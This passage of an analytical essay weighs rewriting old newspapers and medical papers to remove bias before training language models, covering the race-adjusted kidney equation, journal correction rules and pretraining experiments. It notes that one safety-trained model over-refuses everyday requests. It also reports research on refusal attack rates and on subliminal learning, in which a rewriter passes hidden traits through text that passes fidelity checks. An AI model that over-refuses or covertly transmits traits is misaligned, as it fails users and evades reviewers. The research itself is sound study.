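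A stricter check uses entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A developer can have a model test this in both directions:

- Original → rewrite: does the original support everything in the new version? This catches invented details such as the trees. It could miss softened blame, because someone who stole votes has, in a loose sense, mishandled them.
- Rewrite → original: does the new version still support everything in the original? This catches softened blame, because mishandling votes doesn't imply stealing them. But it also objects to every deliberate removal. "Doyle, an Irishman, pulled two children from the river on Sunday" doesn't entail that Doyle was shiftless, and that was the purpose of the rewrite.

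The second test is useful only if a developer splits the original into separate claims, marks the ones to remove and checks that the rewrite keeps the others. A model can mark the claims, but if it classifies every mention of race as prejudice, it will mark Langston's race for removal, and the check will not detect the loss. Entailment models can also misread irony or old-fashioned language.

Some researchers ask a model or a panel of people to give rewrites an overall score. In *MBIAS*, Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) trained a model to remove bias from text and used a version of GPT-4 to judge the results. According to GPT-4, 88% of the rewritten texts kept their factual information, and 83% of the claims agreed with the original. The reference rewrites, which people had reviewed, scored lower on both measures. Either those rewrites lost or changed more facts than the model's did, or these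 scores are a poor guide to factual accuracy.

The human ratings suggest that a rewrite can score well for keeping the content even when it changes the meaning. The model changed "Women just aren't good at science" to say that women may face challenges in science but have made significant contributions. Three people rated how well such outputs kept the content, and this one averaged 4.9 out of 5, although it rejects the original claim. The model also rewrote an insult about the United States having "a seven-year-old as its President" to say that the country had "a young leader", which turns an insult about maturity into a claim about age. That rewrite still scored 4.3. The raters seem to have given credit for staying on the same topic.

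A log of edits is useful only if it is complete. The rewriter's own lists omitted the changes to "disposing of" and "cussedness". A file-comparison program would have found both, but it can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones, and it would mark nearly every word of the Duluth conversation as new. All of these checks start from the transcribed text, so they miss any error that the transcription software introduced.

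Developers can correct for some of these weaknesses by having historians check a random sample. Johansen and colleagues demonstrate the method with tax records for 3,271 people in Stockholm in 1920. A simple model guessed each person's gender from their name and was right 81% of the time, but its mistakes shrank the estimated gender wage gap from 0.82 to 0.71 on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the estimate with the true gender of 326 randomly chosen people brought it back to 0.81.

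The same idea can estimate how often rewriting changes a fact:

estimated rate = checker's rate in the whole corpus + (historians' rate − checker's rate) in the sample.

Suppose an automatic checker finds changed facts in 4% of all rewritten passages. Historians then read 500 random passages and find changed facts in 10%, while the checker flags 3% of the same 500. The estimated share of all rewritten passages with changed facts is 4 + (10 − 3) = 11%, give or take two or three percentage points. The sample has to be random because convenient or interesting passages would not show the checker's typical mistakes.

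This gives a rate for the corpus but doesn't identify the other damaged passages, and its accuracy depends on how much the historians know. A historian unfamiliar with Langston's election might well accept "the republican party" as a harmless substitute for "white republicans".

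## Old science and medicine, where the claim itself is false

Fidelity to the original is the right test for the place and year of a lynching, but not for a medical paper that gives doctors a mistaken rule, because an exact copy repeats the mistake.

The item about Doyle describes one Sunday in 1887, and nobody will act on it today. Medical papers mostly make general claims in the present tense, so a model that learns a dosing rule from a 1995 paper may repeat it to a nurse without the date. The case for changing the text therefore looks stronger than it does for newspapers. The change could protect patients, and evidence can often settle which version is right, whereas people disagree about what is offensive. But scientists already have rules for correcting published errors, and under them almost nobody may change a paper without telling its readers.

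### How journals correct a paper

Many medical journals follow the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under the ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a journal that finds a factual error publishes a notice of what changed, posts a dated new version and archives all earlier versions. If the error invalidates the paper's conclusions, the journal may retract the paper.

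The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), in its *Retraction Guidelines*, asks for a free-to-read notice that links to the paper, gives the reason for the retraction and names whoever is retracting it. In an early edition, COPE told journals not to remove retracted papers from libraries or electronic archives. The publisher MDPI says in *Amending the Scientific Record* that it stamps "RETRACTED" across a paper and keeps it online for future reference. It removes the text only in exceptional cases, and even then leaves the title and authors' names online.

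COPE wants notices published promptly to limit the harm a bad paper does, and it wants readers to know what they are reading. When members of its council advised on one journal's case, they named transparency as the core principle and asked whether readers would know that the text was "not the article as originally published".

ICMJE allows something close to rewriting. A journal can replace a paper if an honest mistake changed its main results, the underlying science still appears valid and the new version passes review. The journal has to explain the replacement, and ICMJE recommends showing the extent of the changes. A model that silently rewrites a training copy skips the explanation, the review and the record of changes.

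Developers can't rely on retraction notices to identify false claims. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and legal problems, according to *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, so a retracted claim can be true. Most outdated claims never get a notice, so a developer who filtered out every retracted paper would still train on most of the medicine that doctors have abandoned. ICMJE reserves corrections for errors that someone should have recognised at the time, and it states that "evolving science and methods are not errors". For papers more than about ten years old, an editor may reasonably decide not to correct even a real error.

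### The race factor in the kidney equation

One abandoned rule concerns the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how well the kidneys clean the blood. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK) still publishes the equation that most American laboratories used before 2021. In NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, the version for a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre is

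estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if African American.

For a Black man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.6, the estimate without the last factor is 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 18.6. The factor raises it to 18.6 × 1.159 = 21.5, which makes his kidneys appear healthier. Patients not yet on dialysis could start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate fell to 20, so a white man of the same age with the same blood test qualified, while the Black man did not. At 50, a Black man's creatinine had to rise to about 3.8 to reach the threshold, compared with about 3.4 for a white man.

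In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the factor to a 1999 equation. The stated justification was that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", since muscle produces creatinine. Obayemi and colleagues call this a misconception without evidence. The factor did fit the data, because Black participants in the studies behind the equations had higher average creatinine than others at the same measured filtration rate. But the biological explanation lacked support, and the equation applied one average to everyone recorded as "Black", including people of mixed ancestry.

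In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force. It compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard testimony from patients, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. In 2021 it recommended that every US laboratory switch at once to a new equation fitted without race. Using the equation in NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, the same man's estimated GFR is 142 × 4^−1.2 × 0.9938^50 = 19.7. A white man of 50 with the same creatinine also gets 19.7, so both qualify.

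The new equation is fairer in that sense, but it isn't more accurate in every respect. Its developers compared three versions on 4,050 people whose filtration rates had been measured directly.

| Equation | Typical error for Black participants | Typical error for others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
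| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

NIDDK acknowledges in *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* that the 2021 equation may widen the difference in error between the two groups. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old equation and warns that the new one would cancel the kidney disease diagnoses of 5.51 million non-Black adults. NIDDK prefers measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, alongside creatinine. This improves accuracy, but doctors don't yet routinely order the cystatin C test.

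So besides correcting a false statement, the task force judged which errors do the most damage and whether race belongs in a medical formula at all. A rewriter told to remove racial bias from the 2009 paper would probably delete "× 1.159 if African American". That edit produces the equation in the middle row of the table, which is the worst of the three for Black patients and which the task force did not recommend.

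### What the training copy could say

A developer has four main options for the 2009 paper. The table gives a model's likely answers to two questions about the man with a creatinine level of 3.6. These answers are predictions based on how pretraining works, not test results.

| Training copy | What is his estimate by current practice? | What would a laboratory have reported in 2015, had he been 50 then? |
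|---|---|---|
| As printed | Perhaps 21.5, which is out of date | 21.5, correct |
| Equation silently replaced | 19.7, correct | 19.7, wrong |
| Paper removed | 19.7, if newer papers are in the corpus | Uncertain, unless other texts give the old equation |
| Note that a new equation superseded it in 2021 | 19.7, if the model learns to use the note | 21.5, correct |

Silently removing the race factor from old papers on kidney function could lead Black patients to miss transplant waiting time they are owed. Since January 2023, American hospitals have had to backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the old kidney function equation held back, under a policy set out in *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* from OPTN, the national transplant network. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller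 and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hospital must document that a patient's result was above 20 with the race factor and would have been 20 or lower without it. A chatbot trained on silently corrected papers might tell a patient that their old result would have been 19.7, and the patient might conclude that they had nothing to claim.

HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports on a study in which 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. The policy's introduction coincided with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. At the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 eligible patients regained time, but another 104 did not because the hospital couldn't find the necessary laboratory results. Those patients needed the biased results, exactly as a laboratory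 had reported them, to prove how much waiting time they had lost because of the bias.

Replacing the equation would also damage the rest of the paper, because its tables report how well the old equation performed. Changing one paper would achieve very little, because more than a decade of studies, manuals and patient leaflets used the same equation. A developer who changed them all would falsify the methods of much sound research. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, for example, analyses patient data from 2009 to 2018 mainly with the 2009 equation, because doctors at the time based their decisions on it.

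The note is the best of the four, provided the model uses it. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers often fail to stop a model from believing a plausible claim, and an equation in a medical journal looks very plausible. But a modern corpus also contains many texts from after 2021 that confirm the note, which probably helps. NIDDK's page is a good template. It gives the old equations "for reference purposes only", names the recommended replacement and explains why a doctor might still need the old ones to interpret earlier results. A note that said only "this is racist and outdated" would leave out the information that patients and doctors need most.

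### Models that repeat old medicine

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, and two doctors reviewed every answer. Each model gave some answers based on debunked ideas about race. Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race to estimate kidney function and defended it with the false claim that Black people have different muscle mass. All four models wrongly stated that skin thickness differs between Black and white people, but correctly denied that white people have larger brains.

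Omiye and colleagues suggest that human graders, who score a model's answers in a later stage of training, may have corrected the best-known racist claims. If so, less famous errors survived because nobody thought to ask about them. Rewriting would have the same problem, since a rewriter that has learned the myth about skin thickness will not correct it.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the kidney error. They asked three models to estimate GFR for 20,000 simulated patients, then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 equation to the answers. GPT-4 raised its estimates for Black patients by 15.3%, close to the 15.9% in the 2009 equation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised them by 22.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro by only 0.8%. All three models, which their developers have since replaced, were released well after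 the 2021 recommendation, so publishing better papers did not reliably remove the old factor from models' answers.

Tests of newer models are more encouraging, but they measure something different, whether a model's answers vary with a patient's race or sex. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain that were identical except for race and sex, which some versions hinted at only through a name. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in pain ratings was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. They are less sure about opioids, because their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. *Assessing and mitigating demographic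 bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy when it worked from text. It found a few small ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about as many as chance would produce in 108 comparisons.

The recent evidence on treatment decisions is encouraging, but it reveals little about outdated formulas, because a model can treat two patients alike and still give an obsolete equation when a doctor asks for one. None of these studies compared models trained on different versions of the medical literature, so they can't show whether any improvement came from the pretraining text or from later training.

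Models are poor at recognising retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, the reason they gave was often wrong. They mislabelled only 28 of 34,070 sound papers as retracted, so they had learned something about retractions, but far too little to rely on.

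A likely explanation is that retraction notices often fail to reach the copy used for training, as Gracia found. A developer could match papers against a public database of retractions and insert the notices before training, which takes little effort and requires no rewriting. A language model asked to identify retracted papers from memory would miss most of them. Thelwall notes that a chatbot that looks up a paper online can do better, if it checks for a retraction.

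### Names that scientists have changed

Scientists do sometimes replace offensive names from the past. In July 2024, botanists meeting in Madrid voted 351 to 205 to change more than 200 names of plants, fungi and algae that contained *caffra* or a related form, which derive from a slur against Black people in southern Africa. Dropping one letter gives *affra*, so the coast coral tree, *Erythrina caffra*, became *Erythrina affra*.

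Opponents of such changes want scientific names to stay stable so that researchers in different countries and centuries can find the same species. For this reason, the commission that governs animal names has refused to treat ethical objections as grounds for renaming species. The botanists' change was easier to accept than most because it was small and followed one rule. It also left every scientific claim alone, since *caffra* does not describe the tree and the preserved specimen that fixes the name's meaning is unchanged. Nobody proposed reprinting the old botany books, so anyone who reads one needs to know both spellings. A model also needs both spellings in its training data. If *caffra* were replaced throughout the corpus, the model could not identify the tree on a herbarium label from 1890.

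Changing author names is a closer parallel to silent rewriting. Since about 2020, publishers including the American Chemical Society, PLOS and Wiley have let authors change their names on published papers. Many who ask are transgender. The publisher updates the paper and normally issues no correction notice, because a notice would reveal what the author wants to keep private.

Changing an author's name on a published paper without a public notice departs from the transparency that COPE's advisers call the core principle. Publishers accepted this for reasons that rarely apply to old texts: a living author requests the change, it concerns only that author's identity, and a public notice would itself cause the harm the change is meant to prevent. The methods, data and conclusions stay the same, and the paper's permanent identifier still leads readers to it. Some older citations will no longer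 match the name on the paper, which is a real but minor drawback. A developer can follow the same policy by using the updated version of a paper, but the policy doesn't support altering the author's conclusions.

### Racial science

These cases suggest that developers may correct false claims but should leave offensive ones alone. The argument for this rule is that evidence can show a claim is false, whereas offence depends on the reader. The rule is hard to apply to racial science, whose claims are both false and offensive.

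In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. A rewriter could replace his claim with "Enslaved people ran away because they wanted to be free." The new sentence is true, but it would make Cartwright, who defended slavery, appear to oppose it. A student who asked the model how doctors had justified slavery would also lose one of the clearest examples.

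Cartwright wrote in 1851 that running away was a disease. The claim is false, but correcting it inside his own text would misrepresent what he wrote. Correcting the kidney equation in old documents would likewise misrepresent what laboratories did, since they multiplied by 1.159. If a claim is false, that is a good reason to tell the model so, but not to change the record of who made it.

Cartwright also reported that Black people's lungs held about 20% less air than white people's, and used this to argue that forced labour was good for them. This claim long outlasted drapetomania. Doctors adjusted lung tests for race into the 21st century, and GPT-4 gave normal values for Black people as 10–15% lower in tests by Omiye and colleagues. European and American specialist societies endorsed equations without race only in 2023, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*.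 *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) counts at least eight clinical algorithms that have dropped race since 2020.

The error in a claim like this one is also hard to locate. A measured average can be accurate for the people measured, who may have grown up with worse food and air, while the conclusion that the difference is inborn is false. Changing the number would mean inventing data, and deleting the passage would remove the record of how a practice that some patients have experienced began. Separating the measurement from the inference takes a specialist, whose explanation belongs in a note.

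The rule about false claims is right that developers should give medical errors priority over insults. A developer who worries about patients can write a new document that gives the equation with its 2021 date, explains what it replaced and repeats it often enough for the model to learn it. This adds the correct equation to the corpus without attributing it to anyone who wrote in 2009.

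## What training on rewritten text does to a model

Supporters of rewriting predict that a model trained on rewritten copies of old newspapers will be less prejudiced than an identical model trained on the originals. Researchers can test this, but the closest experiments so far use modern text, and their results depend heavily on the rewriting method and on what the researchers measured.

### Two experiments that disagree

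Maini and colleagues, whose rewriter turned the Duluth caption into a parent's talk with a child, trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages scored for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. One model learned from all the pages and another only from pages that scored 0. The team then added material in stages: rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3, then conversations in which an assistant turns down a request based on a page that scored 4 or 5, then moral lessons about such requests, and finally a tag inserted at random points in harmful passages.

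The models also went through ordinary safety training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. To test how well the refusals lasted, the team trained each model a little further on school maths problems, because even harmless extra training like this tends to weaken refusals. The team then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

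| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added | About 8% |

Filtering the text made the model less safe than leaving it unaltered. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages cut the rate by 10.2 percentage points compared with the safest pages alone, but by only 5.2 compared with the unaltered text. They credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but in their own figures the lessons cut the rate by 5.1 points and the refusals cut it by 8.5. Each stage includes everything before it, so the table doesn't show the effect of rewriting or tagging alone.

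Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, got the opposite result for rewriting. They invented a small medical world in which compounds lead to good or bad health outcomes, and trained models with 135 million parameters on sentences about it. They counted a sentence as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a compound that causes it. They counted a sentence that started from the compound and warned of the bad outcome as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects.

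The team treated the harmful sentences in several ways and gave each model two tests. One put pressure on the model's refusals during use, and the other came after further training on harmless examples.

| Treatment | Attack success under pressure | Attack success after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the harmful sentences | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Filter them out | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Filter them out and insert safety judgments | 7.6% | 2.2% |

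A stricter filter, which removed every mention of a bad outcome, brought both rates close to zero. It also cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, because the model no longer learned about side effects.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the rewriters kept. Li and colleagues used a template that calls the bad outcome dangerous but still names the compound. The model therefore learns the dangerous fact along with the warning, much as other models learned false claims from documents marked as false. The rewriter in the Maini experiment could be vague, as in the Duluth example, and vagueness may help keep a model from learning dangerous details.

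The filters also differed. Maini and colleagues removed everything that scored above 0, including pages with only mild problems. The filter in the medical world removed one type of sentence but left the same facts elsewhere, stated in the other direction. Models could still work backwards from "drug B leads to heart failure" to the harmful answer, so the rate of harmful answers after filtering was 30.6%.

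The tests also define failure differently. In the medical world, a model fails only if it names a correct compound, so a model that never learned the fact can't fail. The other experiment counts complying with a harmful request as a failure, and a model can comply without knowing anything dangerous.

The Li result is weak evidence against rewriting the item about Doyle, because in the medical world the fact itself does the harm, whereas the contempt for Doyle is separate from the rescue. The result is more relevant when a rewriter repeats a false claim about a group in order to condemn the claim.

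### Judgments added to the text

The safety judgments that did so well in the medical world are a form of annotation. After each passage of up to about 100 words, software inserts a verdict of safe or unsafe, with a category of harm if unsafe. Because the verdict follows the passage, it can't affect how the model predicts that passage, but it is meant to give the model a habit of judging. When the model later writes something harmful, it tends to add the verdict "unsafe" and stop.

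Li and colleagues repeated the method on 100 billion tokens of real web text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The resulting model withstood their tests better than the one Maini and colleagues had released. It also caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model trained on the judgments only after pretraining. Maini and colleagues found a similar pattern with their tags. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tags were included in pretraining, and around 30% of the time when they were introduced only in later training.

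This evidence supports part of Arnett and colleagues' case for making pretraining data safe, but it is discouraging for the open models they had in mind. The web-text model had low attack success rates when its developer controlled later training and use. Without that control, its rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless training, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful training.

Safety measures can also make a model refuse too much. Maini and colleagues tested their measures on 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects and found no loss of helpfulness. Li and colleagues, however, found that the released model often refused everyday requests. It scored 13% on a test of following precise instructions, against 27% for an ordinary model trained on a sixth as much text. A history tutor with this fault might refuse to discuss lynching.

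Neither experiment measured prejudice or knowledge of the past. A model can refuse to help with fraud and still rate a job applicant called Doyle below one called Harlan. Maini and colleagues found that their safer models performed about as well as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks cover science, common sense, maths and general knowledge, so they would not show whether a model had lost knowledge of how newspapers once wrote about the Irish.

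### Swapping "he" and "she"

Most experiments on prejudice itself concern gender, because a program can replace "he" with "she" fairly reliably. No such simple swap exists for "shiftless".

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT on text that included gender-swapped sentences and compared it with the standard model on several tests. In one test, the model fills the blank in sentences like "Maria studied ___ at college", and the researchers count how many of its suggestions depend on the person's gender. They also tried dropout, which leaves the text unchanged but switches off random parts of the network during training. This makes it harder for the model to rely on any one association.

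| Test (closer to 0 means less gender bias) | Standard model | Swapped text | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking "she" to jobs that women usually hold | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Judging whether "a man" or "a woman" is more like "a nurse" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Filling blanks after words like "the poetess" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Filling blanks after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Guessing occupations from real biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

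Swapping worked very well on two tests and hardly at all on first names, probably because the program swapped gendered words and left names alone. On real biographies it made no difference beyond the margin of error. A developer could therefore conclude that swapping had nearly solved the problem or that it had done nothing, depending on whether they looked only at the second row or only at the last.

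Dropout did much better than swapping on names, but it reduced accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to from 0.93 to 0.88, while swapping barely reduced it. With both methods, the improvement carried over into later training and the treated models relearned the associations more slowly, which is a point in favour of acting during pretraining.

More recent models also respond to swapping. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a short stretch of pretraining on altered text for two partly trained models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. (The "history" in the title is the models' training history, and the paper doesn't use old documents.) In documents that mentioned an occupation for which a model showed bias, they changed all the pronouns of the stereotyped gender to the other one. They then asked the models questions about sentences such as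 "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The models relied less on stereotypes to work out who "she" was, for both mostly male and mostly female occupations.

This experiment isolates the effect of the text unusually well, because nothing else about the training changed. But the team tested the models right after training on the altered text, so the effect might fade over the rest of pretraining. The program also changed pronouns throughout a document without checking whom they referred to. A page about a real engineer named John could end up calling him "she", and the team did not test how this affected the models' answers about such people.

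### Making the text neutral

Another approach is to remove gender from the text instead of reversing it. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy rewrote 250 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia. A program replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and 91 gendered nouns such as "headmaster" with neutral ones. In one example, a "fireman" called Zachary becomes a "firefighter", and "his parents' relationship" becomes "their parents' relationship". The sentence is still readable, but Zachary's name is now the only clue to his gender.

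Researchers trained one set of word representations on the original text and one on the neutral text. The score for associating men's names with careers and women's with family fell from 1.28 to 1.06, and the score for male and female occupations fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The score for associating men with science barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.19. Scores on general tests of word meaning fell by at most 0.01.

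They also picked the words with the strongest male and female associations in the original model and checked whether a classifier could still separate the two groups using only the new representations. It was 96% accurate, compared with 98% before, so rewriting every pronoun in the corpus had removed very little of the information about gender.

A common method for correcting a model after training did even worse on this test. It brought most of the stereotype scores close to zero, but the classifier still separated the words at least as well as in the original model. Bartl and Leavy therefore have some evidence that changing the text removes more of the underlying bias than a correction that targets one measure, though neither removed much of it.

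Studies of full language models show similar results. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) reports an overall fall in stereotyping and harmful language after three models were fine-tuned on text with gender-neutral nouns. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) examined GPT-2 models that had received this kind of training. The models had learned to use singular "they", but they preferred it even when an earlier word made the person's gender clear, so they lost a distinction that readers sometimes need. Masculine references were also still the most probable after neutral nouns, although the training was supposed to remove that assumption.

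### How bias survives a rewrite

Another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues helps explain why. They tested whether a model learns a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" from documents that mention both Paris and France. Just before the point in training when a model normally learned a set of facts, they replaced all such documents with unrelated ones, which changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the text. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, the team had to replace every document that mentioned either half of a fact, up to 44% of the text.

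A model can evidently pick up a connection from earlier text or through a chain of other associations. One vague rewrite is therefore unlikely to erase the Duluth event from a model's memory if other documents describe it. For the same reason, rewriting the passages that state a stereotype may not remove it from the model.

An invented police-court column from 1887 might read, "Fined for drunkenness: P. Doyle, M. Kelly, T. Murphy." Suppose officers patrolled the Irish wards more heavily and let drunken bankers go home. The column would still be accurate, contain no offensive words and score 0 in the Pleias pipeline. But a model trained on a few thousand such columns would associate Irish surnames with drunkenness, even if a rewriter had removed the word "drunkard" from the whole corpus.

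The only way a developer could weaken this association without falsifying accurate records is to add other texts about Irish people, which would give the model other things to associate with the name Doyle. But none of these experiments compared adding texts with rewriting them.

### What the rewriter passes on

Rewritten text carries traces of the model that wrote it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses the term "bias inheritance" for social bias that passes from one model to another through generated training data. A model that removes a reporter's contempt for the Irish could introduce its own modern biases, which today's reviewers are less likely to notice.

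A model also learns the style of its training text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) showed a modern model examples of old prose and asked it to continue in the same style. Its output did not match the style of the period. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still distinguish it from authentic period prose. If a modern model rewrote passages from 1887, a vintage model trained on them would learn the modern model's style as that of some writers of the time.

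Reviewers could in principle catch these traces by reading the text. Subliminal learning is more troubling because a model can pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by telling a model to love owls and having it generate only number sequences. After they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers, the copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

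Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether this can happen through paraphrasing, which is much closer to rewriting a newspaper. They told a model to love a particular animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects faithfully. A second model scored every paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words connected to the animal. They then fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

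| Animal | Extra preference, compared with paraphrases from a neutral model |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 percentage points |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The dolphin lover's paraphrases worked almost as well when the sentences insulted dolphins, as in "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing," raising the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Insulting sentences paraphrased by a neutral model produced no significant rise, so merely mentioning dolphins was not the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect for tigers in a version of Llama 3.1, the model family that Pleias and Maini's team both used for rewriting.

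If political or racial attitudes transfer in the same way, a developer could check every rewritten passage against the original, find no errors and still train a model that picks up the rewriter's prejudices. But Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and they had told the rewriter to be obsessed with the animal.

The effect is likely to be much weaker in pretraining. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model. A new model that starts pretraining from random numbers shares no such origin with the model that rewrote its training text.

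The effect may also depend on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on number sequences. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the team trained the whole model, as pretraining does.

The effect of training also depended on the opening instructions. One model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same instructions as the training, and in 13% when the test had no instructions.

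Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works, so we can't tell whether their result depends on LoRA. For now, sensible precautions that take little effort are to choose a rewriter from a different family than the model being trained, record which model rewrote each passage, and test that model directly for prejudice. The risk is greatest for a company that has a model rewrite text and then continues training the same model on the results.

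### Losing variety

Language models tend to produce common words and ideas, so their text is usually less varied than text people write. If a model trains on such text and then produces the training data for the next model, the loss of variety can build up. Researchers call this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which models lose rare information, and a late stage, in which their output becomes narrow and repetitive.

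Historical texts contain a lot of rare information. An 1887 newspaper might mention Boston's hostlers, draymen, teamsters and hod carriers. If a rewriter calls all of them "workers", each sentence stays true and inoffensive, but a model trained on the result learns less about who did what work in the city.

How much of this happens depends on how much text is rewritten. Suppose the historical part of Common Corpus makes up 4.4% of a 20-trillion-token training run, and a developer rewrites 5% of that part. The rewritten text is then about 0.2% of the total. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result in which a model can stop improving as its training data grows even if only 0.1% of that data is generated, though practical experience has been far less alarming.

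*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* draws on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training on one round of rephrased web pages caused no collapse. Given enough data, a mix of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary text. Textbook-style chapters that a model had written from scratch did worse, and some mixtures containing them showed the pattern that theories of collapse predict.

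Rephrasing probably does less damage because each page starts from human writing. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted modern English, so a model could have lost the vocabulary of 1887 without affecting the results.

Bias can also increase when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on short biographies written by people. They then had it generate new biographies from the opening words of real ones, trained it on the new biographies, and repeated the process.

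| Measure | Human biographies | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test, % correct | 42.1 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| Gap between men and women in recognising occupations | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Overall social bias score | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences, % | 57.8 | 61.3 | 55.6 |

After one round of training, all three measures of bias had risen while general knowledge had barely changed, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmarks would have missed the problem. The pattern is less consistent than the paper suggests, because the preference for stereotyped sentences later fell below its starting point. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the occupation gap also rose and then fell back. A model that makes up most of a biography has far more room to introduce stereotypes than one that rewords a finished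 article.

*Context Collapse* also describes keeping the human originals in the corpus alongside the generated text, which is a well-supported way to limit the drift. Developers who rephrase for quality can easily do this, but those who rewrite to remove prejudice can't, because the originals contain that prejudice. They could keep the originals and label them with their date and source, but then they would be annotating as well as rewriting.

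### Old bird names

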